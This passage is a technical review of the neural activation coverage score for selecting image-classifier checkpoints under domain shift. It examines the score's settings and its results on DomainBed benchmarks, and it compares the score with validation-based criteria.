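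$$\frac{|X|}{M\,O^*},$$

which is the same for every neuron, however its states are spread. The score therefore tells us about the shape of the distribution only for thresholds between these extremes.

The threshold can also reverse the order of two models. Suppose a second model has a single neuron with counts of 96, 1, 1, 1 and 1. With $O^*=1$ it scores 1.00, higher than neuron 1's 0.80. With $O^*=20$ it scores 0.24, below neuron 1's 0.55. Four stray pictures account for most of its score at the low threshold. Liu and colleagues advise against a low $r$ for a similar reason, because a low $r$ lets noisy activations dominate the coverage.

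They also warn against a very high $r$, because many similar pictures can then make one state look far better covered than other states that matter. Bursts of camera-trap frames have the same effect, since a single five-frame burst can fill a bin when $O^*=5$.

An intermediate threshold is $O^*=|X|/M$, the number of pictures each bin would hold (20 in the example) if the states were spread evenly. This is the same as setting $r=1$, and the score then equals the overlap between the neuron's histogram and a flat one. For neuron 1, the overlap is $0.20+0.20+0.10+0.05=0.55$. At $r=1$, the score measures how evenly the training data fill the neuron's range, and a perfectly flat histogram scores 1.

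### The same function as a detector

The coverage function can also score a single picture. The network computes the picture's activation states, and the score is the average of $\Phi_n$ at those states over the neurons. Liu and colleagues add up these averages over several layers and flag the picture as out-of-distribution if the total is below a threshold. In the two-neuron example with $O^*=20$, a picture whose states fall in bin 3 for neuron 1 and bin 2 for neuron 2 scores $(0.5+0.2)/2=0.35$, while a picture with both states in bin 1 scores 1. Averaged over the training pictures, the detector's score is 0.91 for neuron 1 and 0.97 for neuron 2. Neuron 2 has the narrower range, which raises the detector's score on training pictures but lowers the score used for model selection.

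### How wide are the bins?

It is unclear how the bins should be spaced. In the early version, Liu and colleagues divide the interval into equally wide bins. A later version and the published paper describe bins "with logarithmic scales", but the published formula for the score still evaluates the coverage function at the evenly spaced points $1/M, 2/M,\dots,1$, as it would for equally wide bins.

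"Logarithmic" bins could become narrower only towards 0, or towards both 0 and 1. The pytorch-ood library has functions for three kinds of spacing: equal, equal after undoing the sigmoid, and symmetric logarithmic, with the narrowest bins near 0 and 1. It uses the symmetric kind. The implementer chose this, so it is not good evidence of what Liu and colleagues did, but the code can be used to compare the spacings. The table counts how many of 50 bins are available for different states. The one-sided row assumes the library's lower limit of one millionth.

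| Spacing | Bins for states between 0.3 and 0.7 | Bins for states above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 25 |
| Equal after undoing the sigmoid | 6 | 25 |
| Symmetric logarithmic | 2 | 25 |
| Logarithmic towards 0 only | 4 | 3 |

A neuron whose states vary between 0.3 and 0.7 can cover 40% of its bins under equal spacing, but only 4% under symmetric logarithmic spacing. If the bins narrow only towards 0, a neuron that always supports the network's prediction can cover at most three bins.

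When the bins are unequal, the score also depends on how they are averaged. Suppose the five bins have widths of 0.05, 0.15, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05, and $O^*=20$. Neuron A has all 100 states in the wide middle bin, and neuron B has 50 in each of the two end bins. If every bin counts equally, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4. If each bin counts in proportion to its width, as the integral in the definition requires, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.1. Reproducing the score requires knowing both the bin spacing and the weights, because either can change which model scores higher.

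### Steepness and number of bins

The steepness $\alpha$ determines which differences between pictures show up in the histogram. In the example with four classes, $\alpha=1$ puts all four states between 0.46 and 0.62, so they would occupy only two of five equal bins. With $\alpha=100$, the states are almost exactly 0, 0.5 or 1, and the two bobcat predictions fall in the same bin even though one is much more confident. A steep sigmoid also hides extreme responses. If a sketch drives a neuron to ten times the largest product it reached in training, the neuron's state can still fall in an end bin that the training pictures already filled.

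With equal, narrow bins and $r=1$, a neuron gets the best score, 1, when the products of its output and derivative follow a logistic distribution centred on zero with scale $1/\alpha$, because the sigmoid makes that distribution flat. (The logistic distribution is bell-shaped, like the normal distribution but with heavier tails.) This one has a standard deviation of about $1.8/\alpha$. If the products follow a logistic distribution twice or half as wide, the score drops to 0.70, and a tenfold difference in either direction gives 0.23. Real neurons won't follow a logistic distribution exactly, but the example shows that $\alpha$ sets a target width. Coverage rises as the spread of a neuron's products approaches this width and falls once the spread exceeds it.

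Suitable values of $\alpha$ vary widely between layers. For the detector on ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues chose 3,000 in layer 4, 300 in layer 3, 0.01 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 1. They explain that deep layers often vary over a smaller range and so need a steeper sigmoid. The right $\alpha$ also depends on the implementation. ResNet-50 averages a 7-by-7 grid of outputs before its classifier, so the derivative at each grid position is 1/49 of the derivative at the average. pytorch-ood multiplies outputs by derivatives at each position and then averages, so the products are 49 times smaller than if it had used the averaged outputs and their derivatives. To get the same states, it needs an $\alpha$ 49 times larger.

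In the early version, Liu and colleagues measured how sensitive the detector is to each setting. The table gives the false-acceptance rate for a large ResNet (BiTS-R101x1) trained on ImageNet, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar pictures.

| Setting | Values tried | False-acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness $\alpha$ | 100; 500; 1,000; 5,000; 8,000 | 94.2; 35.3; 0.3; 8.4; 14.4 |
| Density threshold $r$ | 0.25; 1; 2; 10; 100 | 71.3; 0.3; 2.3; 34.8; 75.6 |
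| Number of bins $M$ | 10; 100; 1,000; 5,000; 10,000 | 56.8; 44.6; 42.9; 24.1; 0.3 |

Intermediate values of $\alpha$ and $r$ work best. The best $r$ is 1, where a flat histogram just reaches full coverage. Increasing $M$ improved results up to the largest value tried, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a closer approximation of the true density.

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's false-acceptance rate on pictures of house numbers is 0.08% in the early version and 14.33% in the published one. The two versions differ in network training, evaluation procedure and detector settings, so neither figure is necessarily wrong. But such a large change suggests that the table is better evidence of the detector's sensitivity than of its performance.

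More bins need more pictures. In PACS, three source domains provide about 6,000 training pictures after a fifth is set aside for validation. If $M=10{,}000$, as in the early version's model-selection experiments, at least 4,000 bins per neuron must be empty. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.6 with $O^*=1$, or 0.006 with $O^*=100$. Low scores don't harm the ranking, but when most occupied bins hold a single picture, the score at $O^*=1$ depends partly on chance. For the detector in the published paper, Liu and colleagues chose 50 to 1,000 bins per layer. The switch to logarithmic spacing may be one reason far fewer bins were enough.

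### What it costs

Computing the score takes one forward pass of the training images through each candidate model, plus a backward pass from the prediction to the chosen layer. For ResNets, the backward pass covers only the final classifier and the averaging step before it. On PACS, scoring 17 checkpoints means processing about 102,000 images, compared with about 25,500 for source-validation accuracy. Scoring still takes far less compute than the extra training runs of leave-one-domain-out validation.

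A team could reduce the computation further by using only a sample of the training data. Liu and colleagues built the ResNet detectors from 1,000 training images and the ViT-b16 detector from 50,000, less than 5% of the training set in each case. They fill the histogram batch by batch, so they never have to hold all the images in memory at once.

The histogram is small. For layer 4 of ResNet-50, it needs about 20 million counters with 10,000 bins per neuron, and 102,400 with 50. Liu and colleagues list the growing overhead of more bins as a limitation. They considered replacing the histogram with a formula for the density, but think it would be hard to find one that suits different architectures.

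Once the pass is done, trying other settings takes little compute. A new $O^*$ needs only the stored counts. A new $\alpha$ or $M$ needs the product of output and derivative for each picture and neuron, which is about 12 million numbers for PACS and ResNet-50. Because recomputing the score is easy, it is tempting to try many settings and report the one that looks best.

### What the score leaves out

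The score uses labels only to remove misclassified pictures. After that, twenty pictures fill a bin equally well whether they all show bobcats or half show coyotes. So a neuron that separates the species by a small margin can score higher than one that separates them by a large margin, as in the earlier example of networks A and B.

The score also treats all neurons alike, including those that respond to the background. In the bobcat example, suppose the network relies on a neuron that responds to rocks, and rocks fill anywhere from none to most of the picture at the old sites. The neuron's states can then spread over much of the range, so a network that uses the background can get a high coverage score.

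Like the earlier per-neuron criteria, the score ignores which neuron states occur together. Yuan and colleagues' covariance-based measure accounts for this, though Kim and colleagues argued that it could use the covariance matrix more fully.

The activation state carries some information about other neurons, because the probabilities $p_k$ depend on all of them. For a bobcat on grass, the shape neuron may have its usual output while the grass neuron makes the network's prediction less certain, which moves the shape neuron's state towards 0.5. A weak response from the shape neuron itself would bring the state equally close to 0.5, so the two cases look the same in the histogram.

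### When the score changes but robustness does not

The coverage score avoids the scaling problem of Yuan and colleagues' measure. Doubling a layer's outputs and halving the weights applied to them doubles $z_n$ and halves $\partial D/\partial z_n$, so their product and the activation state stay the same.

Changing the scale of the logits changes the score. If the final classifier's weights and biases all double, every logit doubles. The predicted class for each picture stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged on any data, shifted or not, but the probabilities become more extreme. In the example with four classes, the bobcat probability rises from 85% to 99%, and the product of the neuron's output and derivative rises from 0.48 to 1.18. With $\alpha=1$, the neuron's state rises from 0.62 to 0.77.

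Greater confidence can raise or lower the coverage score, depending on $\alpha$. If the products are narrower than the target width, greater confidence spreads the states out and raises coverage, but if they are already wider, it pushes the states towards 0 and 1 and lowers coverage. Networks often keep becoming more confident after their accuracy has levelled off, so the score can drift up or down over the late checkpoints, where selection is hardest, even if none of them is more robust than the others. Rescaling each candidate's logits to the same average confidence on the source data before computing the score would show how much of the ranking comes from confidence alone.

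An undertrained network can get a low score for two reasons. Its predictions are close to uniform, so $p_k-u_k$ is small and all its states are near 0.5. It also misclassifies more of the training pictures, so fewer enter the histogram. Suppose neuron 1 has the same distribution of states at an earlier checkpoint, but the network classifies only 80 of the 100 pictures correctly. The neuron's counts are then 48, 20, 8, 4 and 0, and with $O^*=20$ its score is 0.52 instead of 0.55.

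If the threshold $O^*$ is at least as high as every count, this effect alone determines the ranking. The score is then $|X|/(MO^*)$, where $|X|$ is now the number of training pictures that the candidate classifies correctly. Since $M$ and $O^*$ are the same for every candidate, the score ranks models by their training accuracy. At intermediate thresholds, the score mixes training accuracy with information about the neurons. Using the same number of correctly classified pictures from every candidate would separate the two.

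Both effects tend to raise the score early in training, when target accuracy is also rising, so the score and target accuracy can have a positive rank correlation within a run even if the spread of the neurons' states is unrelated to robustness.

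## How the coverage score compared with validation accuracy

The coverage score can rise with target accuracy for reasons unrelated to robustness, so it is worth computing only if it picks better checkpoints than simpler criteria. Liu and colleagues compared it with source-validation accuracy on VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. They fine-tuned four networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformers ViT-t16 and ViT-b16) on the source domains with ordinary training (ERM). Each network had three random trials with each of the 16 domains as the target, for a total of 192 runs.

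Liu and colleagues used training settings from earlier work and compared only checkpoints from the same run. They took readings every 300 steps, up to step 5,000. For each run, they recorded each criterion's rank correlation with target accuracy and the target accuracy of the checkpoint that criterion ranked first.

Their oracle seems to choose models using different images from those used to measure the reported accuracy, because they set aside a fifth of every domain for validation. If so, its lead over the other criteria isn't inflated by picking whichever model had the highest reported accuracy by chance.

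### The main results

The first table gives the average correlation with target accuracy, multiplied by 100 as in the paper. The first figure in each cell is for source-validation accuracy and the second is for the coverage score.

| Network | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 34.3 → 50.3 | 68.7 → 74.2 | 83.5 → 84.9 | 39.6 → 40.4 | 56.5 → 62.5 |
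| ResNet-50 | 31.4 → 28.7 | 58.5 → 62.1 | 67.9 → 69.2 | 37.1 → 40.2 | 48.7 → 50.0 |
| ViT-t16 | 38.0 → 49.6 | 89.3 → 90.7 | 98.7 → 99.1 | 22.7 → 23.3 | 62.2 → 65.7 |
| ViT-b16 | 18.8 → 37.4 | 41.4 → 45.0 | 58.3 → 63.2 | 0.9 → 20.2 | 29.9 → 41.5 |

The second table gives the target accuracy of the chosen checkpoint in percent, with the oracle's in brackets.

| Network | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
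|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.1 → 75.8 (77.7) | 79.0 → 78.9 (80.5) | 55.6 → 55.8 (56.2) | 37.4 → 39.5 (44.5) | 61.8 → 62.5 (64.7) |
| ResNet-50 | 77.7 → 76.4 (79.8) | 84.6 → 85.3 (86.1) | 65.0 → 65.2 (66.0) | 46.1 → 47.1 (50.8) | 68.3 → 68.5 (70.7) |
| ViT-t16 | 77.4 → 78.0 (79.1) | 69.8 → 71.0 (72.0) | 61.2 → 61.3 (61.4) | 36.3 → 36.7 (41.3) | 61.2 → 61.7 (63.5) |
| ViT-b16 | 78.7 → 79.2 (81.0) | 87.8 → 88.8 (90.2) | 80.1 → 80.5 (81.2) | 45.5 → 47.9 (52.2) | 73.0 → 74.1 (76.2) |

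The coverage score had a higher correlation than validation accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and data set, and it chose the more accurate checkpoint in 14. Averaged over the data sets, its correlation was higher by 5.93 points for ResNet-18, 1.28 for ResNet-50, 3.49 for ViT-t16 and 11.61 for ViT-b16. Target accuracy was higher by 0.70, 0.17, 0.54 and 1.07 percentage points, in the same order.

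These gains close roughly 24%, 7%, 24% and 34% of the gap between source validation and the oracle. Average regret falls from about 2.7 points to 2.0, so most of the possible gain from choosing better checkpoints remains unrealized.

TerraIncognita, the camera-trap data set, accounts for about 60% of the total gain in accuracy. It also has by far the most room for improvement, because source validation falls 4.7 to 7.2 points short of the oracle. On OfficeHome, source validation falls at most 1.1 points short, and the coverage score adds 0.04 to 0.41 points.

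The coverage score's gains in correlation often did not coincide with its gains in accuracy. VLCS had the largest average gain in correlation (10.9 points) but the smallest in accuracy (0.1). On its VOC2007 domain, the coverage score raised ResNet-18's correlation from 33 to 62 but selected a checkpoint that was 1.5 points less accurate. All four networks did slightly worse on VOC2007 with the coverage score. With ResNet-18 on TerraIncognita, the correlation barely changed but accuracy rose by 2.1 points.

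### How much of the gain could be noise

The averages look more consistent than the results for individual target domains, which Liu and colleagues give in an appendix. Across the 64 combinations of network and target domain, the coverage score had a higher correlation than validation accuracy in 42, a lower one in 21 and the same in one. It chose the more accurate checkpoint in 38, the less accurate in 23, and tied in three. The median gain in accuracy was 0.23 points, and a few large gains raised the mean to 0.62. The largest were 6.1 points for ViT-t16 on the sketches in PACS and 5.9 for ViT-b16 at camera site L100.

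The correlations are also imprecise because each case had only three trials. The appendix lists 128 correlations, one for each criterion in each of the 64 cases, and 39 have a standard error above 10 points. Of those 39, 24 are for source-validation accuracy and 15 are for the coverage score, so the coverage score was somewhat more stable from trial to trial.

Averaging each target domain over the four networks and treating the 16 results as independent gives a rough estimate of the overall gain. The mean gain in accuracy is 0.62 points, with a standard error of 0.28 and a 95% interval from just above 0 to 1.2. The mean gain in correlation is 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.1. Both gains are probably real for these data sets, but the true uncertainty is larger than these standard errors because runs with different targets from the same data set share training data.

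The paper's text highlights ViT-b16 on TerraIncognita, where the correlation rises from 0.9 to 20.2. This 19.3-point gain has a standard error of about 9 points if the standard errors of the four camera sites are combined, again as if they were independent. Even 20.2 is a low correlation. The checkpoint chosen by coverage score was 2.4 points better than the one chosen by source validation and 4.4 points worse than the oracle's.

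The coverage score failed most clearly on LabelMe, one of the VLCS domains, with ResNet-50. Its correlation with target accuracy was −2.04, compared with 35.29 for source-validation accuracy. The checkpoint it chose had 60.27% target accuracy, compared with 65.16% for the one chosen by validation accuracy and 68.69% for the oracle. The standard errors were small (2.7 points for the correlation and 0.6 for the accuracy), so the three trials must have failed in much the same way, and the result probably wasn't due to chance. Yet on the same domain with ViT-t16, the coverage score raised the correlation from 41 to 70. A team with one network and one new domain can't tell in advance whether the score will help or hurt.

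### Which baselines are missing

Source-validation accuracy is the only practical criterion that Liu and colleagues compared with the coverage score. The most obvious omission is the number of training steps. With ViT-t16 on OfficeHome, source-validation accuracy has a correlation of 98.7 with target accuracy, probably because this small network was still improving on both kinds of data when training stopped. Any quantity that rises steadily during training would do about as well there, so the coverage score's correlation of 99.1 doesn't show that it measures robustness.

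Accuracy on the training pictures would also have been a useful baseline, since the coverage score includes only correctly classified pictures and becomes a measure of training accuracy at some settings. A third possible baseline is source-validation accuracy smoothed over neighbouring checkpoints. On PACS, a single measurement of validation accuracy has a standard error of more than half a point, so its ranking of the later checkpoints is partly random. A smoother quantity that followed the same trend could correlate more strongly with target accuracy even if it had no new information about the shift.

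The paper also doesn't test the score on broader choices, such as which network or learning rate to use. Under source validation, average target accuracy was 61.2% for ViT-t16 and 73.0% for ViT-b16, so the choice of network mattered far more here than the choice of checkpoint. Comparing coverage scores between networks would be hard because their layers and numbers of neurons differ, but comparing two runs of the same network with different learning rates would avoid that problem. Liu and colleagues call the score a criterion for evaluating model robustness, but their evidence supports it only as a rule for when to stop training.

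### Tuning the score to agree with its rival

Liu and colleagues could not use target accuracy to choose the score's settings ($M$, $\alpha$ and $O^*$) without leaking information about the target data. They chose the settings that gave the score the highest rank correlation with source-validation accuracy, reasoning that validation accuracy gives some information about how learning is progressing.

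Tuning the coverage score to agree with source-validation accuracy uses no target data, but it favours settings that reproduce the criterion the score is supposed to improve on. Suppose one setting ranks the checkpoints exactly as source-validation accuracy does, and another agrees with it only half as well but predicts target accuracy much better. The tuning picks the first, and the coverage score then selects the same checkpoint as source validation. The reported gains therefore come from whatever disagreement remains after tuning. The tuning may also have discarded better settings and favoured ones that mostly measure training progress.

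The values on offer differ between data sets:

| Data set | Bins $M$ | Steepness $\alpha$ | Threshold $O^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 50; 1,000 | 1; 500; 5,000 | 1; 500; 5,000; 10,000 |
| PACS | 50; 1,000 | 0.01; 0.1; 0.5 | 1; 500; 5,000; 10,000 |
| OfficeHome | 50; 1,000 | 0.01; 1; 100 | 1; 500; 5,000; 10,000 |
| TerraIncognita | 50; 1,000 | 0.01; 0.1 | 5; 10; 30; 50 |

Liu and colleagues don't explain why the ranges differ. If they narrowed them after seeing target accuracy on these benchmarks, the search design used some information about the targets, which is the leak Zaveri warned about. If they narrowed them by looking at the source data, there was no leak. Either way, a team with a new data set would still have trouble choosing a range for $\alpha$, since the values in the paper run from 0.01 to 5,000.

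Under some of the settings, the score no longer measures how fully the data fill each neuron's range. PACS and VLCS have fewer than 10,000 training images whichever domain is the target, so with $O^*=10{,}000$ the score only ranks checkpoints by training accuracy. Training accuracy usually follows source-validation accuracy closely early in a run, so a search that rewards agreement with source-validation accuracy could well select this threshold. The list of ranges does not show which values the search selected.

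The low values of $\alpha$ have a similar effect. In a ResNet, the logits are weighted sums of the neurons' outputs, averaged over the image. Adding up the product of output and derivative over all the neurons gives

$$\sum_{n} z_n\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_n}=\sum_{k}(a_k-b_k)(p_k-u_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $b_k$ is its bias, the constant that the classifier adds. Suppose the biases are negligible and the network is very confident, with the winning logit 10 units above the other six on PACS. The sum is then about 8.6. Spread over ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, that is about 0.004 per neuron. Single products can be much larger, and positive and negative ones partly cancel, but 0.004 gives a rough idea of the scale.

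Near the neutral state, the sigmoid is approximately $0.5+\alpha x/4$, where $x$ is the product. With 50 equal bins, a state leaves the two central bins only if it differs from 0.5 by more than 0.02. At $\alpha=0.5$, the highest value available for PACS, $|x|$ must exceed 0.16, about forty times the average. At $\alpha=0.01$, $|x|$ must exceed 0.4 even with 1,000 bins. Most neurons would then occupy only two bins, one for pictures where they support the network's prediction and one for pictures where they oppose it. The logarithmic bins of the published version are wider near 0.5, which makes this crowding worse.

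By contrast, for detection with ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha=3{,}000$ in the same layer. So on PACS and TerraIncognita, which have the largest gains in accuracy, the ResNet results may depend little on the spread of each neuron's states. Reporting the chosen settings and the result for training accuracy alone would show whether this is the case. The calculation does not apply directly to the transformers, because their measured layer is not the last one before the classifier.

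### Changes between versions

The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 34.84 for the coverage score with ViT-b16 on TerraIncognita, and the published version reports 20.22. The correlation for source-validation accuracy is 0.92 in both. Between the versions, Liu and colleagues changed which neurons they measured and how many bins they used. The drop of almost 15 points is about as large as many of the gains in the first table, so the choice of layer and number of bins may matter as much as the choice between coverage and validation accuracy.

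Some of the figures for source-validation accuracy on other data sets also changed. The settings of the coverage score can't affect those figures, so something in the training or evaluation must have changed as well. The published paper also gives two different correlations for VLCS with ResNet-18, 52.29 in the text and 50.29 in the table. The table is probably right, because it matches the stated gain of 16.02 points.

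### Other training methods and more target data

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on PACS with ResNet-18 and two training algorithms designed for domain generalization, CORAL and SelfReg. CORAL penalizes differences between domains in how the network's features vary together. SelfReg pulls together the network's representations of images from the same class.

| Training algorithm | Correlation, validation → coverage | Target accuracy (%), validation → coverage |
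|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 70.06 → 76.55 | 80.68 → 81.54 |
| SelfReg | 61.76 → 66.85 | 80.66 → 80.92 |

The gains in correlation are close to the 5.45 points for ordinary training on the same data set. This is mildly reassuring, because an algorithm that acts on a network's features could have distorted a score computed from them. However, the table has no standard errors, and the gain of 0.26 points with SelfReg is small compared with the variation between trials elsewhere in the paper. The experiment also doesn't show whether the coverage score can choose between CORAL, SelfReg and ordinary training, because Liu and colleagues again compared only checkpoints from the same run.

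Liu and colleagues ran another experiment to investigate the low correlations. On VLCS with ResNet-18, for example, the coverage score's correlation is only about 50 out of a possible 100. They suspected that the benchmarks have too little target data, since no DomainBed data set has more than six domains. So they trained a ResNet-50 on iWildCam, which has 323 domains and 203,029 pictures, and computed the rank correlation using random samples of different sizes from the target data.

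The correlation with target accuracy rose as the sample grew, and the coverage score's correlation stayed higher than that of source-validation accuracy in most cases. The rise fits the explanation that noise in measured target accuracy lowers every criterion's correlation. A larger random sample from a collection with many cameras contains both more pictures and more cameras, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

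With ResNet-50 on LabelMe, the checkpoint chosen by the coverage score was 8.4 points worse than the oracle's. A test set of a couple of thousand pictures has a standard error of about one point, so this failure would remain with a larger test set. The low correlations on iWildCam's smaller samples, however, are a measurement problem.

### Training networks to raise coverage

Coverage and target accuracy could correlate across checkpoints because both depend on training time. Deliberately raising coverage and checking whether target accuracy improves is a better test of whether one causes the other. Tian and colleagues built a training method on this idea before Liu and colleagues introduced their score.

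At each layer, the method rescales the neurons' outputs so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. A neuron counts as activated once its rescaled output exceeds a threshold $t$, which is 0.005 in most of the PACS experiments. At the start of each pass through the data, all neurons count as inactive. As training proceeds, the method removes activated neurons from the list and rewards higher outputs from the rest:

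$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathcal L_c-\lambda\,\mathbb E_x\sum_{n\in I}\tilde z_n(x).$$

Here $\mathcal L_c$ is the ordinary classification loss, $I$ is the set of neurons that are still inactive, $\tilde z_n(x)$ is the rescaled output of neuron $n$ for picture $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. Training passes each picture through the network twice, once unchanged and once altered, for example by cropping, flipping or changing colours. A second term penalizes the difference between the gradients from the two versions, so that the network learns similar things from both.

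The most informative experiment trains ResNet-18 on a single PACS domain and tests it on the other three, with each term removed in turn. The table gives average accuracy on those three domains. The baseline uses the altered pictures but neither term.

| Source domain | Baseline | Coverage term only | Gradient term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 42.5 | 43.6 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Art | 69.9 | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.6 |
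| Cartoons | 74.5 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Sketches | 42.8 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 53.1 |

The coverage term alone raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.8 points, and the gradient term alone by 1.5 to 5.1. Adding the coverage term to the gradient term helped in all four cases, but the gain was only 0.4 points when the source was cartoons, compared with 7.7 when it was sketches. The table gives no standard errors, so the smaller differences could be noise. On CIFAR-10 images with strong artificial corruptions, average accuracy was 76.6% with a standard augmentation method, 77.8% with the coverage term added, 77.6% with the gradient term added and 79.2% with both.

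Tian and colleagues also trained on three domains at once, the setting in which Liu and colleagues tested their score. On PACS with ResNet-18, the full method reached 86.2%, compared with 79.2% for the baseline and 85.2% for RSC, the best competing method. They did not test the two terms separately in these experiments, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from coverage.

To check whether any penalty on the neurons would help, they replaced the coverage term with an L1 penalty, which pushes outputs towards zero. With sketches as the source, this gave 46.1% accuracy, compared with 53.1% for the full method. The L1 version seems to have kept the gradient term, which gave 45.4% on its own. If so, discouraging activity with L1 made little difference while encouraging it with the coverage term helped a good deal, which is fairly good evidence that the direction of the penalty matters.

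They also looked at individual neurons in the network trained on sketches. Under ordinary training, one unit in the third block of ResNet-18 stayed inactive on the sketches but became active on pictures from the other domains, without responding to anything recognizable. With their method, the same unit responded to eyes, which help identify people. The example illustrates the mechanism that the coverage argument predicts, but it doesn't show how common that mechanism is, because they chose a unit that was inactive under ordinary training and pictures that ordinary training got wrong and their method got right.

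Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on PACS with an extra loss term based on the entropy of the neurons' outputs, which is meant to measure how widely those outputs spread. They either maximized or minimized this term. They used raw outputs instead of activation states because the state already contains a gradient, so training on it would require second derivatives.

| Training | Average target accuracy on PACS (%) |
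|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.01 |
| Maximizing the entropy term | 79.77 |
| Minimizing the entropy term | 76.60 |

Minimizing the term lowered average accuracy by 2.41 points, while maximizing it raised accuracy by 0.76. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the gain may be due to chance. Judging by the standard errors for the separate domains, the average for ordinary training alone is uncertain by about 0.4 points.

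What the term rewards is also unclear. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$H=-\sum_n p_n(z_n)\log p_n(z_n),$$

where $p_n(z_n)$ is the probability of neuron $n$'s output under the distribution from the training data. They explain that maximizing it pushes neurons into unexplored parts of their range. But $-p\log p$ increases with $p$ until $p$ reaches about 0.37. For most outputs in a histogram with many bins, the printed formula would therefore reward moving towards more common values. The code may compute something different, such as the usual entropy over all the bins, in which case the explanation would hold.

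These experiments make it more plausible that neuron activity affects accuracy after a shift. They are weaker evidence for selecting models by the coverage score, because they change the networks in ways that ordinary training does not. Extra loss terms alter all the weights, and a term can improve a network by reducing overfitting, regardless of its effect on coverage. Neither paper reports the coverage scores of the altered networks, so it is unknown whether the score would have ranked them correctly. Tian and colleagues also set their threshold so low that a neuron counts as covered if it responds at all, whereas the coverage score requires many pictures in each part of the neuron's range.

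Even if raising coverage improves generalization, coverage may differ among ordinary checkpoints for other reasons. For example, a network's confidence changes during training, which changes its coverage score. To test coverage directly as a selection criterion, one could train networks with different strengths of the coverage term, match them on source-validation accuracy, and check whether the coverage score ranks them by target accuracy.

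### Later uses of the score

No independent retest of the model-selection result has turned up, although one may exist. Computing time is unlikely to have prevented one. Liu and colleagues report that with ResNet-50 on a single consumer graphics card, the experiments took about 4 hours for PACS or VLCS and 8.5 hours for TerraIncognita.

Later work, including the pytorch-ood library, has mostly focused on out-of-distribution detection. Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, extended the detector to regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class. A regression network has no class probabilities to compare with a uniform distribution, so they replaced the KL divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the prediction and the average prediction on familiar data. For a single output, this is the distance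 in standard deviations.

Franke and colleagues trained small networks on ten tabular data sets and created shifted inputs by adding noise with a mean of four standard deviations. They compared the coverage-based uncertainty with two common alternatives. One measures how much ten trained networks disagree. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network ten times with random neurons switched off. Coverage was best at distinguishing shifted inputs from ordinary ones on six of the ten data sets. This may be partly because they tuned the settings on artificial shifts of the same kind.

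On unshifted data, Franke and colleagues measured how well each method's uncertainty predicted the size of the network's errors. Coverage had the lowest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten data sets. They see this as an advantage, because the score responds to unfamiliar inputs without being much affected by ordinary mistakes. For model selection it is a warning, because the case for the coverage score assumes that a network errs more often in states that its training data rarely reached, and rare states predicted errors poorly, at least on familiar inputs.

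## Other criteria computed from the source data alone

A team can compute many other criteria for a candidate model without any data from the new site. It can measure accuracy on a source domain that the model did not train on, check how well the model's predicted probabilities match how often it is correct, or examine the network's features and weights, as the coverage score does. Liu, Li and colleagues proved that no such criterion can always pick the best model, so these criteria are best judged by how they compare with source-validation accuracy on real shifts.

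### Holding out a whole source domain

Leave-one-domain-out validation is more like the move to a new camera site than pooled source validation is, because it tests the model on a domain it did not train on. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the two, leave-one-domain-out validation did worse on several data sets. They averaged accuracy over the held-out domains, and Zaveri tested whether a score that also penalizes uneven results would do better.

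Let $A_e(c)$ be the balanced accuracy on source domain $e$ of a model trained with hyperparameter configuration $c$ on the other sources. Balanced accuracy is the share of examples labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. With $m$ source domains, Zaveri's first criterion gave equal weight to the average domain and the worst one:

$$J(c)=\frac12\cdot\frac1m\sum_e A_e(c)+\frac12\min_e A_e(c).$$

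Zaveri searched 100 configurations with this criterion and 100 with pooled validation, and repeated both searches ten times on PACS and on a set of product reviews. On PACS, this criterion led to target accuracy 0.12 points lower than pooled validation did (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83). On the reviews, target accuracy was 0.34 points lower (−0.65 to −0.05).

The next criterion subtracted the standard deviation across the held-out domains from their mean:

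$$R(c)=\bar A(c)-\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_e\big(A_e(c)-\bar A(c)\big)^2}.$$

A configuration with accuracies of 60%, 62% and 64% on the three held-out domains scores 60.4. One with accuracies of 50%, 66% and 76% scores only 53.3, even though its mean is higher (64% against 62%).

To see how such scores relate to target accuracy, Zaveri trained a fixed pool of 64 configurations for each of the eight target domains in VLCS and OfficeHome. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with target accuracy for each data set and the average regret over all eight targets.

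| Source score | Correlation, VLCS | Correlation, OfficeHome | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 0.806 | 0.941 | 0.94 |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.668 | 0.980 | 2.06 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.16 |

Leaving domains out gave a slightly better ranking on OfficeHome and a much worse one on VLCS. The mean had a higher correlation than the mean minus standard deviation on both data sets, but its regret was almost twice as large. The correlations are high partly because the pools contained many poor configurations, which any of the scores can rank near the bottom. The best configuration was 2.8 to 9.5 points better than the median one, depending on the target.

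### A rule fixed before the test

Zaveri then combined the two kinds of validation in a rule that keeps the 16 configurations with the highest pooled validation accuracy and chooses the one with the highest $R$. Zaveri froze the rule before training anything on TerraIncognita or SVIRO, a set of synthetic pictures of the back seats of ten car models. These two data sets gave 14 new target domains.

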